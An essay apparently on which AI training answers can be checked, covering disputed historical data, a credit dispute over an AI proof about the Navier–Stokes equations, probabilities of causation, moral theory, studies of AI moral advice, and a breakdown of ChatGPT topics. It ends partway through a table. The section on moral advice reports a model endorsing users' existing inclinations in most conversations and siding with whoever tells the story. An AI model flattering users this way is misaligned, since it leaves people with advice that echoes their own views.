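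A high score on any of these tests shows that a model agrees with the experts who wrote the answers. That is nearly the same as being right about the date of a dynasty, but it may not be for harder questions. In 2019 a team used Seshat to argue in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become large and complex. Bret Beheim and colleagues then showed that the analysis had treated missing data as evidence that a society had no such gods, and that the result depended on this choice. Small early societies mostly had no writing, so their beliefs were the least likely to leave a record. The team retracted the paper in 2021, although it later defended a similar conclusion with a new analysis. A model trained to match the first set of answers would have learned the mistake.

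### Where the Navier–Stokes method came from

A dispute from September 2026 concerns whether OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow drew on unpublished work by Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. People usually blame lost records when they can't settle a claim about the past, but here everyone involved is alive and much of the record probably still exists.

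The two sides agree on part of the chronology. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that OpenAI started work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI says that it later realised the rumour was related to Alpöge and Buckmaster, and that its agents reached a proof on 5 September. Buckmaster and Alpöge had made significant progress on the problem but had not published it.

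Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his group's work. He had also been using OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI denies having seen the work and says his prompts could not have influenced its model. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) also reports that the company denies any ties to the other research.

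The similarity between the methods is weak evidence that OpenAI had seen the unpublished work. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a published strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, and the European Mathematical Society (2026) also traces OpenAI's approach to their work and that of Fan Zheng. If similar methods were 95% likely if OpenAI had seen the unpublished work, and 80% likely if both teams had simply read the same papers, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, which is hardly any evidence. The timing is weak evidence too, because both sides accept that the rumour came first. An unusual step or mistake that appears in both proofs and in none of the published papers would be much stronger evidence, for the same reason that a shared copying error is.

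OpenAI's records could contain evidence of this kind. Its staff guided the successful group of agents with follow-up prompts, which the company says drew on the agents' own intermediate results. An outside examiner could read those prompts, search the 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged on the problem, and look for ideas with no apparent source in the agents' earlier work. Finding one that matched Buckmaster's drafts would be strong evidence for his account, but the absence of a match would be weaker evidence against it, since a hint in conversation might only have affected which line of work the staff chose to encourage.

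A speaker's motives are harder to establish than their words. Live Science's title comes from a question that Buckmaster says he heard in a meeting with OpenAI employees on 6 September and describes as a warning. Even a recording that confirmed every word might not show whether the speaker meant a threat or clumsy advice.

People could also agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether OpenAI "drew on" the other work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. If OpenAI knew only the rumour, some mathematicians would say that it took nothing from Buckmaster and Alpöge. Others would say that learning a famous problem may be within reach greatly helps anyone deciding where to send 10,000 agents.

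## Claims about what would have happened otherwise

OpenAI started work on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing a rumour. Any claim about whether its agents would have found a proof that week without the rumour is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. People rely on such claims when they give credit, assign blame, regret a decision or judge a policy. A family that blames a doctor for a patient's death usually thinks better care would have prevented it. A nurse who regrets leaving her hospital job thinks she would have been happier there. A minister who says that a subsidy saved 50,000 jobs is comparing the actual number of jobs with the number there would have been without the subsidy, which nobody observed.

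Claims about causes are closely related to claims about what would have happened otherwise. On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Suzy's rock caused a window to shatter if the window would not have shattered without it. Philosophers now generally agree that this account is too simple. If Billy's rock was a second behind Suzy's, the window would have shattered anyway, but Suzy's rock still broke it.

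### What a perfect trial leaves open

A randomised trial can't show how any one patient would have done under a different treatment, but we can still learn something about individuals from its averages. Tian and Pearl (2000) worked out exactly how much in *Probabilities of Causation*.

Suppose that in a perfect trial 50% of people recover with a treatment and 30% recover without it. It is tempting to conclude that the treatment cures 20 people in 100 and makes no difference to the others. But it might cure 50 and stop another 30 from recovering:

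| Type of person | If the treatment harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 30 | 0 |
| Recovers only with the treatment | 20 | 50 |
| Recovers only without it | 0 | 30 |
| Doesn't recover either way | 50 | 20 |

In both columns, 50 people recover with the treatment and 30 without it, so the trial can't distinguish them. If p₁ is the recovery rate with the treatment and p₀ the rate without it, the share of people who recover because of the treatment has these limits:

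max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ share ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀)

Here the share could be anywhere between 20% and 50%. Adding a million participants would make the two recovery rates more precise but wouldn't narrow this range, because both columns fit the rates perfectly. A trainer could mark "between 20% and 50%" as right but would have no basis for marking "35%" right or wrong.

The same arithmetic applies to harm. If 50% of people exposed to a chemical fall ill and 30% of comparable unexposed people do, the chance that the chemical caused a particular exposed person's illness is at least 20/50, or 40%, and could be 100%. Courts have often required that an exposure more than double the risk, which guarantees a chance above 50%. This chemical fails that test, even though it may have caused every illness among the exposed.

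### What narrows the range

We can get an exact answer by assuming that the treatment never stops anyone from recovering. Only the first column is then possible, so the share is 20%. Tian and Pearl show that this assumption is partly testable. If it is true, then when people from the same population choose for themselves whether to take the treatment, between 30% and 50% of them must recover. A recovery rate of 25% would therefore refute the assumption, though the assumption could still be false if the rate were 40%.

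We can also assume that how people would do with the treatment is unrelated to how they would do without it. The share would then be 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops estimates based on these two kinds of assumption and acknowledges that both may fail in practice.

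Collecting more informative data is safer than making an assumption. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) shows that recording people's characteristics can narrow the range. Suppose half the people in a trial are young, and 80% of them recover with the treatment and 10% without it. Among the old, 20% recover with it and 50% without it. The treatment then cures 70–80% of the young and 0–20% of the old, which averages to 35–50% of everyone. The lower recovery rate among treated old people also shows that the treatment harms some of them, so the assumption that it harms nobody is false.

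Combining a trial with records of people who chose for themselves can do even better. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a man who died after choosing to take a drug. In a trial, 1.6% of people died with the drug and 1.4% without it. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 people who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. Together, these figures show that the drug killed the man, although it looks nearly harmless in the trial and even protective outside it. The trial implies that if none of the 2,000 people outside it had taken the drug, 1.4% of them, or 28, would have died. Those who avoided the drug account for all 28 deaths, so nobody who chose it would have died without it, and it killed both of the users who died.

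This conclusion requires both sets of figures, and it is fragile. If the trial had found that 1.5% died without the drug, 30 deaths would be expected, and the two users could have been among them. The chance that the drug killed the man could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%. A court would need very large samples and good reason to think that the people in the trial resembled everyone else.

### Whether there is always a fact to find

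The table places every patient in one of four types, which assumes each patient has a definite outcome under the option they didn't receive. Tian and Pearl accept that this assumption is not a good approximation in quantum physics, where chance may be built into nature. Philosophers disagree about whether counterfactuals in general have definite answers.

The two best-known theories come from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Both use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone, and rank them by their similarity to the actual world. "If the match had been struck, it would have lit" is true if the match lights in the most similar worlds where someone strikes it. Worlds where the match is also wet don't count, because they differ from ours more than striking the match requires.

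Stalnaker's theory picks out a single most similar world, while Lewis allows ties and requires the result to hold in all the tied worlds. If the French composer Georges Bizet and the Italian composer Giuseppe Verdi had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian? A world where both are Italian seems no closer to ours than one where both are French. So on Lewis's theory it is false that Bizet would have been Italian, and also false that he would not have been. Stalnaker replies that "most similar" is vague here. On either precise reading, one of the two answers is true, but nothing settles which reading is correct.

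The principle in dispute, conditional excluded middle, is that either "it would have" or "it would not have" must be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* gives a strong argument for it. Most people say there is a 50% chance that a fair coin nobody flipped would have landed heads if flipped, and a 50% chance that it would have landed tails. These can't both be true, so their chances add up to a 100% chance that one of them is true, which is hard to explain if sometimes neither is.

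In *Illusions of Commutativity*, Todd, Rabern and Schwarz ask readers to imagine 100 such coins, identical in every way and governed by pure chance. If the principle holds, there is a fact about how each would have landed, perhaps tails for the first and heads for the second. But nothing about the coins or the rest of the world could explain the difference, and it is hard to see how anyone could find out. They conclude that neither answer is true.

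Everyday language seems to favour the principle. "No student would have passed if they had goofed off" sounds equivalent to "every student would have failed if they had goofed off", which suggests no third possibility. Todd and colleagues reply that "no student thinks they passed" also sounds equivalent to "every student thinks they failed", although some students may have no opinion. The reply weakens the evidence from language but doesn't answer the argument from probability. *Consequences of conditional excluded middle* defends the principle and accepts the startling result that the physical facts don't settle all other facts.

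A trainer doesn't have to resolve this dispute, because on any of these views nobody could justify marking "it would have landed heads" as right, and "it would have had a 50% chance of landing heads" is a good answer. Many everyday questions can also be made more definite. For example, "Would the nurse have been happier if she had stayed?" may have no answer until someone specifies whether she stays on the same ward, with the same manager, for one year or ten.

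### Counterfactuals in history

*Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) argues that anyone who explains a single event needs to ask "what if" questions, which historians have often dismissed as parlour games. A researcher who can't run an experiment has only two ways to test whether one thing caused another. They can compare other real cases, some of which lack the supposed cause, or imagine the same case without it. Comparing real cases also relies on a counterfactual, because it assumes that the cases would have been alike in other relevant ways if the cause had been different.

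Fearon's main example is the claim that a "cult of the offensive" helped cause the First World War. Stephen Van Evera argued that European leaders greatly overestimated the advantage of striking first. If they had known how strong defence was, they could have waited before mobilising, and the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small. Scott Sagan objected that states had adopted offensive plans partly to protect their allies. If their armies had been purely defensive, their threats on an ally's behalf might not have deterred anyone, which could also have led to war.

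The disagreement is about what else would have changed. The philosopher Nelson Goodman used the term cotenability for the requirement that the imagined change be compatible with everything the argument keeps the same. Fearon expects small causes, such as a single decision, to meet this requirement more easily than large ones such as nationalism. But even a small change with huge consequences may not identify a cause worth naming. Pascal suggested that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter. The First World War might then never have happened, but her actual nose hardly made that war more likely than countless other futures.

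In 1996 Philip Tetlock, who also ran the study of 25-year forecasts, and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging such arguments. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, reviews and revises them:

- **Clarity:** the argument specifies what changes and what follows. "If Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived" could mean that the gunman missed, that he killed only the archduke's wife, or that nobody attacked. Austria might have reacted differently to each.
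- **Logical consistency:** this is Goodman's cotenability. The economist Robert Fogel imagined America without railways and suggested that cars might have developed instead. Jon Elster objected that people able to build cars could also have built railways.
- **Minimal rewriting of history:** a few hundred votes in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2001, but a democratic Soviet Union in 1945 would have needed decades of different history.
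- **Fit with established theory:** the step from the change to its consequence relies on a theory that has support elsewhere.
- **Fit with established statistics:** the predicted consequence agrees with what usually happens in similar cases.
- **Projectability:** the general rule behind the argument also predicts real cases that nobody has examined yet, so it could turn out to be wrong.

A counterfactual can meet one criterion very well and still be doubtful. Gore's victory requires almost no change to history, but its consequences are disputed. Frank Harvey studied Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers and the faulty intelligence of the time, and concluded that Gore probably would have invaded Iraq, though many people assume he would not have. Levy also points out that international relations has few well-established laws, so the criterion about theory is often the hardest to meet.

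Levy adds that the chain of events should be short. If an argument has five steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole chain has a 33% chance of holding. With ten steps, the chance is 11%. History might also have reached a similar outcome even if one event had been different. The Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku in 1965 preceded a major escalation of the war, but the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy compared such attacks to streetcars, because another would soon have come along.

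### How experts judge near misses

Criteria leave room for judgment, and experts' judgments depend partly on their theories. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, asked professional observers of world politics how easily well-known events could have gone differently. Those strongly committed to a general law, such as the stability of nuclear deterrence, were more likely to deny that history had come close to contradicting it. So were those who preferred settled explanations. Their judgments therefore aren't independent evidence for the law, though they may still be right, since a person with good evidence for a law should doubt alleged near misses.

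In an experiment about the Cuban missile crisis, experts looked back and estimated how likely a peaceful ending, and a more violent one, had been at successive points between 16 and 29 October 1962. When they judged all the violent endings together, the two estimates added up to only slightly more than 100%. When they judged six kinds of violent ending separately, the total rose well above 100%, even though the probabilities of all the outcomes can't add up to more than that. For example, a 70% chance of peace and a 10% chance of each of the six alternatives add up to 130%.

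Breaking the question into parts made particular disasters easier to imagine but gave the experts no new facts about Kennedy or Khrushchev. Tetlock and Lebow warn that the more effort experts put into exploring alternatives, the more likely they are to give too many of them too much probability. Asking only about what happened can instead make it seem inevitable. Tetlock and Lebow recommend asking both ways and reconciling the answers. Even then, estimates that add up to 100% may be badly wrong, as with distant forecasts.

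### Which counterfactuals have good support

Counterfactuals are easiest to check when they concern a system that someone can run again. A person can use a computer to replay a chess position with a different move, or rerun a program with a different input, and see what happens. This works because the starting state is recorded and the rules are fixed.

When events can't be rerun, the next best evidence is a well-tested mechanism and a short causal chain. Fearon notes that nobody needs a statistical study to show that a bullet through the heart killed someone. Doctors know what such a wound does, and hardly anything else could have killed the victim at that moment. If the victim was already dying of cancer, he would clearly have survived that afternoon without the bullet, but it is much less clear whether he would have lived another year.

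Good statistics can support a probability even when the outcome of a single case remains uncertain. Levy mentions American football, where analysts can estimate each team's chance of winning at every point in a game. Records of many similar games can show that a missed kick lowered a team's chance of winning by about 30 percentage points, but not that the team would otherwise have won.

The counterfactuals people argue about most tend to lack all these advantages. If Britain had stayed out of the war in August 1914, British troops would almost certainly not have fought at Mons later that month. Whether Germany would have beaten France is much less certain, because it depends on several battles and on how other countries would have responded. Whether there would have been a second world war depends on 25 more years of decisions by people who would have lived in a different Europe, and no available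 evidence comes close to settling it.

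## Judgments of value

Even if historians knew exactly how Europe would have developed had Britain stayed out of the First World War, they could still disagree about whether Britain was right to fight. "Britain was right to fight" is a normative claim, a claim about what is good or right, or about what ought to be done. In everyday life, normative claims are usually mixed with factual ones, which are often easy to check.

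Suppose a city raises its bus fares by 20% and keeps street parking free. A resident says the policy is unfair because it hits poor people hardest. Her complaint has several parts:

| Part of the complaint | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on bus fares | Look at a survey of household spending |
| She applies the same standard to other flat charges, such as passport fees | Compare her statements |
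| If a fair charge takes the same share of everyone's income, this fare is unfair | Work out whether it follows |
| Most residents think the fare is unfair | Hold a poll |
| A fair charge takes the same share of everyone's income | No agreed check exists |

Checking the first four parts would settle many real arguments. If the poorest residents travel free, for example, the complaint would be much weaker. But someone can accept all four and still think that a fair charge makes people pay for what they use. Checking for consistency can reveal an error but can't show that a view is right, because a consistent person may still be wrong throughout. A poll measures what people believe about fairness, which may differ from what is fair. A trainer could reward an AI system for getting the first four parts right and for not presenting the fifth as a fact.

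### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers describe how things are and then switch to saying what people ought to do, without explaining the step. No list of facts about buses and incomes implies that the council ought to lower the fare without a premise about what councils ought to do. That premise also needs support, and facts alone won't provide it.

In 1964 John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from facts alone, using promises as his example. If the mayor said "I promise not to raise fares", she made a promise, which placed her under an obligation, so she ought not to raise them. The argument starts from a recorded fact, and each later step seems to depend only on what words mean. Critics replied that it works only for people who already accept that promises are binding. An anthropologist can report that a community treats certain words as binding promises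 without agreeing that anyone ought to keep them.

In 1903, G. E. Moore argued against another shortcut, which is to define "good" as a measurable property such as pleasure. Someone who knows that an experience is pleasant can still sensibly ask whether it is good, whereas no one who understands the word "bachelor" can sensibly ask whether bachelors are unmarried. Moore concluded that goodness is a different property from pleasure, and that the same argument works against any other natural property.

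Philosophers who identify moral properties with natural ones answer that the same argument would wrongly show that water isn't H₂O. In 1700 people could sensibly ask whether it was, because the meaning of "water" didn't settle the question. "Good" and "what helps people flourish" might likewise name the same property. This is a strong reply to Moore, but it doesn't provide a verifier, because somebody still has to find out which natural property goodness is. Chemists could study samples that everyone agreed were water, but Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons pointed out in 1991 that morality is different. If people on another planet used "water" for a different liquid, we would say that they meant something else by the word. But if they used "right" for whatever maximises happiness, and we used it for keeping to certain duties, we would say that they disagreed with us.

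### What could make a moral claim true

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. They point out that we call past societies that accepted slavery mistaken, rather than saying slavery was acceptable until people changed their minds. They add that the usual objections to realism would also undermine claims few people want to give up. For example, nobody can observe that we ought to believe what the evidence supports, yet scientists rely on it. If realism is right, moral questions have a ground truth, but on most versions of realism people can reach it only by argument. A trainer could use a very good reasoner as the verifier, but would have no independent way to measure how often it was right.

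Relativists think that a moral claim is true or false only relative to a standpoint, such as a society's moral code. Gilbert Harman compared this to motion. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving relative to the track, and neither description is more correct than the other. Relativism explains why some moral disputes last for centuries among well-informed people. It also makes moral claims fairly easy to check, because a researcher can study a society's code. But it implies that a reformer who condemns slavery in a society that accepts it is wrong by that society's standards, and the relativist has no further standard by which the reformer is right.

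Constructivists avoid this by tying moral truth to what a suitable procedure would produce. John Rawls asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know what position they would have in society. This gives moral claims a basis that nobody has to discover in nature and that one group can't impose on another. But the result can depend on the details of the procedure. People might have to choose between a society where half have a welfare level of 10 and half have 100, and one where half have 30 and half have 50. Rawls argued that they would protect themselves against the worst outcome, which favours the second society. The economist John Harsanyi, using a very similar procedure, argued that they would maximise their expected welfare, which favours the first, where the average is 55 instead of 40.

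Expressivists think that "stealing is wrong" mainly expresses disapproval rather than describing anything. This would explain why people who sincerely call something wrong usually have some motive to avoid it, and how two people can agree on every fact about a policy but disagree about the policy because they want different things. The best-known objection, from Peter Geach, concerns arguments like "if lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong; lying is wrong; so getting your brother to lie is wrong." This argument is clearly valid, but someone who asserts only the first premise hasn't expressed disapproval of lying, so "wrong" seems to need a meaning beyond disapproval. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have tried to explain such arguments in terms of consistent attitudes or plans, and philosophers still dispute whether they succeed. If expressivism is right, a trainer can test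 attitudes for consistency but can't check them against facts about the world.

J. L. Mackie accepted in 1977 that moral claims are meant to describe requirements that bind people whatever they want. He argued that no such requirements exist, so all such claims are false. This error theory reads moral language literally, which avoids Geach's problem, and its defenders don't have to explain how anyone could detect such strange requirements. A verifier based on the theory would be trivial to build, since it would mark as false every claim that something is morally wrong. Hardly anyone would want to train a model that way, and many error theorists would keep moral talk because it is useful.

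The 2020 PhilPapers Survey shows roughly how professional philosophers divide. The organisers invited 7,685 people, and 1,785 completed it. Of those who answered a general question, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 26% anti-realism, and 12% something else. About 1,000 answered a more detailed question, on which they could choose more than one view:

| View | Accept or lean towards it | What checking "slavery is wrong" would involve |
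|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | 32% | Finding the right natural property and measuring it |
| Non-naturalism | 27% | Weighing arguments |
| Constructivism | 21% | Working out what the procedure would produce |
| Expressivism | 11% | Testing attitudes for consistency |
| Error theory | 5% | Nothing, because the answer is always "false" |
| Other | 12% | – |

The percentages don't show who is right, and more than half of the respondents worked in the United States. There is also little sign that argument is bringing philosophers closer to agreement. Among people who answered both this survey and one in 2009, support for most positions on moral and other questions changed by less than two percentage points. These are net changes, so individual shifts in opposite directions would cancel out.

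Philosophers agree far more on some practical questions than on moral theory. In the same survey, 82% called first-trimester abortion permissible and 75% called capital punishment impermissible, while none of the three main theories of right action got more than 37%. A trainer could grade a model's answers against the majority view on those practical questions, but the model would learn to match the opinions of one profession.

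### Whether a claim without a check says anything

A. J. Ayer avoided these disputes in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) by arguing that moral claims state nothing true or false. Under his verification principle, a sentence states something only if it is true or false by definition or if some possible observation would bear on its truth, and he thought moral claims met neither condition. In his view, "you acted wrongly in stealing that money" adds nothing factual to "you stole that money" and works like saying the second sentence in a tone of horror.

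The most famous objection is that the principle fails its own test. It doesn't seem true by definition, and no observation could confirm it. Ayer's supporters can call it a proposal about how to use the word "meaningful", which makes it consistent. But if someone thinks moral claims state facts, a proposal gives them no reason to change their mind.

It also proved very hard to write the principle down exactly. In the 1946 edition, Ayer counted a statement as verifiable if, combined with other premises, it implies something observable that those premises don't imply alone. He required the other premises to be verifiable too, or true by definition, so that nobody could smuggle in a convenient one. Alonzo Church, the referee behind Fitch's proof about unknowable truths, showed in 1949 that this didn't work. Take "stealing is wrong" and this odd premise:

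*Either the kettle is cold and the cat is asleep, or the lamp is on and stealing is not wrong.*

1. The premise is verifiable. If we observe that the kettle is hot, the first half is false, so the lamp must be on, which we can also observe.
2. Add "stealing is wrong" to the premise. The second half is now false, so the cat must be asleep.
3. The premise alone doesn't imply that the cat is asleep, so "stealing is wrong" counts as verifiable.

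The trick works for nearly any sentence, and where it fails, the sentence's denial passes instead.

Carl Hempel described a simpler problem in 1950. "The kettle is hot and stealing is wrong" implies everything that "the kettle is hot" implies, so it passes any test that requires only observable consequences. An automatic fact-checker can make the same mistake with the resident's complaint if it confirms the household spending figures and then marks the whole sentence as supported.

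The failure of these versions removes a popular argument that moral claims can't state facts, though it doesn't prove that they do. A claim can be true or false even if nobody can check it, like the one about Caesar's sneeze.

### Substitutes for observation

Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that we have little choice but to appeal to human judgment, because nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the dominant way of doing this, which Rawls made famous. As Baumberger and Brun explain, a person starts with judgments about a subject, looks for principles that account for them, and adjusts both until they agree. In the "wide" version, background theories must also support the result.

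For example, most philosophers in the 2020 survey (63%) would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but only 22% would push a man off a footbridge to his death to save the five. The principle "save as many lives as possible" fits the majority's judgment in the first case but not in the second. Someone might keep both judgments by adding an exception that nobody may use another person's body as a tool, while someone else might keep the simple principle and decide that the reluctance to push is only squeamishness about physical contact. Both views are consistent, and neither person has made an obvious mistake.

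The two people may simply give different weight to simplicity. Beisbart, Betz and Brun, in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a formal model from a person's commitments and a theory that tries to systematise them. A much cruder model is enough to show the problem. Give the simple principle 1 for simplicity and 0.5 for keeping half of the original judgments. Give the principle with an exception 0.6 and 1. If w is the weight on keeping judgments and 1 − w the weight on simplicity, the totals are:

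simple principle = (1 − w) + 0.5w = 1 − 0.5w

principle with an exception = 0.6(1 − w) + w = 0.6 + 0.4w

The simple principle wins if w is below about 0.44, and the other wins above that. The method doesn't determine w. People also start from different judgments, so they can reach different conclusions even if they use the same weights.

Critics add that a person with consistent prejudices could reach equilibrium too. Defenders answer that wide equilibrium requires people to consider every serious argument against their view, which should remove many prejudices. That seems right, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone will reach the same equilibrium, and David Lewis described philosophy's task as finding out what equilibria there are. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that advocates offer the method as an account of justification, not truth. In the survey,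 70% of philosophers who answered thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree.

Other philosophers appeal to an ideal observer. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, an act is right if it would win the approval of someone who knows all the non-moral facts, vividly imagines everyone's experience, has no personal stake, and is consistent. This describes well what people try to do when they judge fairly. But these traits don't determine how much the observer cares about equality compared with total welfare, so two ideal observers might disagree. Requiring the observer to weigh the two correctly would make the definition circular, because the correct weighting could only come from a moral theory.

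Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to automate moral judgment. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, the early system MedEthEx learned from a medical ethicist who rated how strongly four duties applied in each case and then gave a verdict. It needed one definite verdict per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, it could predict what its trainer would have advised.

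### What people rate when they rate moral advice

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 20 dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, his *New York Times* column. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate and asked people which advice was more useful, without naming the source. Raters chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. Academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made the comparison, so their result is compatible with no preference.

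In the main experiment, with 642 people, 53.7% of choices favoured GPT-4 when the sources were hidden and 46.8% when they were shown. The advice was the same in both groups, so the choices partly reflected attitudes to AI. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, also found that people agreed more with moral judgments they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them. The AI judgments came from the very old GPT-3.5 family, but the result is about readers, so it may well still hold.

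Good writing is another explanation for high ratings. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing whether GPT-4 or a person had written them. The published reply *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues that GPT-4's style accounted for its high ratings. Meincke and colleagues partly address this by matching the style to Appiah's, but they acknowledge that they didn't separate the substance of the advice from how persuasively it was worded.

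Even with better controls, it's unclear what raters can recognise. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 600 people in each of two experiments to compare moral analyses. All six models did at least as well as ordinary people on standard dilemmas, but three did worse at picking out what mattered morally in new stories that included irrelevant details. The models are old, but the comparison suggests that tidy dilemmas make the task easier by leaving such details out. Professional philosophers did no better than ordinary people in the second experiment. Perhaps they have no advantage with everyday problems, or the raters couldn't recognise it.

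Comparing models' verdicts with people's avoids the influence of style. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), models agreed with human votes on 62–88% of dilemmas. This tests what people believe, the fourth part of the resident's complaint. Kilov and colleagues point out that a system that predicts people's answers perfectly also reproduces their errors.

Experts can instead list the considerations that a good answer should mention. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote such lists, or rubrics, and leading models met only about 60–75% of the criteria. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) found that 44% of the criteria broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific. Rewriting those criteria raised the average score for the same answers from 70.9 to 89.3.

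Zhu and Lazar also had models write rubrics, and those from three leading models covered 84–89% of the experts' points. They take this as evidence that models are much better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The measure can't separate those two models, so listing relevant considerations is probably easy, and a high score is probably weak evidence that a model weighs them well.

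Trainers might hope that rewarding good arguments would also improve moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this with 156 dilemmas from classic novels, using a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfil both duties in each one. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments per prompt, compared them in pairs, and received a higher reward for the ones it preferred. On a separate set of arguments, its clear preferences matched human ratings of quality 79% of the time, so the reward was a reasonable guide to what people find well argued. Tests on other material gave these results:

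| What the model did | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the accepted moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model also used "must" and "should" more often. It became more decisive and less affected by the order of the options, but it still tended to side with whoever described the quarrel. A larger model might do better, and choosing the moral of a fable tests reading comprehension as much as values. Still, the result suggests that consistency is not a reliable measure of good judgment.

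A model's apparent values can also depend on who is asking. In the experiment where people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 gave away the full amount in all 20 trials when researchers put the decision to it directly. When it advised people and suggested a sum, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as human advisors. It endorsed what the person was already inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Giving everything may be too demanding and £37 may be sensible advice, but a rater who saw only one of these settings would get a very different idea of what the model recommends from a rater who saw only the other.

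## How much of what people ask has no cheap check

How far training on checkable answers can go depends partly on what people ask. If they asked chatbots almost entirely for sums and capital cities, it would hardly matter that nobody can check claims about motives or values. The large studies of AI use sort requests by topic, purpose or stakes, but not by whether anyone could check the answer, so estimating the share that can't easily be checked takes some arithmetic and several debatable judgments. Between 8% and 46% of ChatGPT messages seem to call for claims that nobody can easily check. About another third ask for something that isn't true or false, such as a birthday poem.

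### Sorting ChatGPT's topics

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, used messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model assigned each message to one of 24 topics so that nobody had to read the conversations. It used up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers compared the model's labels with human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Three groups of topics made up nearly 80% of messages: practical guidance (28.3%), writing (28.1%) and seeking information (21.3%).

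Chatterji and colleagues did not ask which answers could be checked. What follows is an original calculation from their figures, not a result of theirs. It puts each topic into one of four classes:

- **Cheap:** a program or a quick search can usually give the right verdict.
- **Costly:** a check needs an expert, an experiment or a long wait.
- **Unsettled:** well-informed people can disagree, and no agreed check exists.
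- **No claim:** the output isn't true or false, as with a short story or a politer version of an email.

The low estimate assumes that checking works wherever that is at all plausible, and the high estimate assumes that it mostly doesn't.

| Topic | Share of messages | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3% | Cheap | 58% cheap, 42% costly |
| Editing or critiquing the user's text | 10.6% | No claim | No claim |
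| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | Cheap | Costly |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | Cheap | Costly |
| Personal writing or communication | 8.0% | No claim | No claim |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7% | Costly | Costly |
| Translation | 4.5% | Cheap | Costly |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | Cheap | Cheap |
| Creating an image | 4.2% | No claim | No claim |
| Creative ideas | 3.9% | No claim | No claim |
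| Arguments or summaries | 3.6% | Cheap | Unsettled |
| Mathematical calculation | 3.0% | Cheap | Cheap |
| Products to buy | 2.1% | Cheap | Costly |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0% | No claim | No claim |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Fiction | 1.4% | No claim | No claim |
| Other media | 1.1% | No claim | No claim |
| Cooking and recipes | 0.9% | Cheap | Costly |
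| Analysing an image | 0.6% | Cheap | Cheap |
| Data analysis | 0.4% | Cheap | Costly |
| Games and role play | 0.4% | No claim | No claim |
| Other, unclear or about the model itself | 4.5% | Not assigned | Not assigned |

Adding up each class gives these totals:

| Class | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
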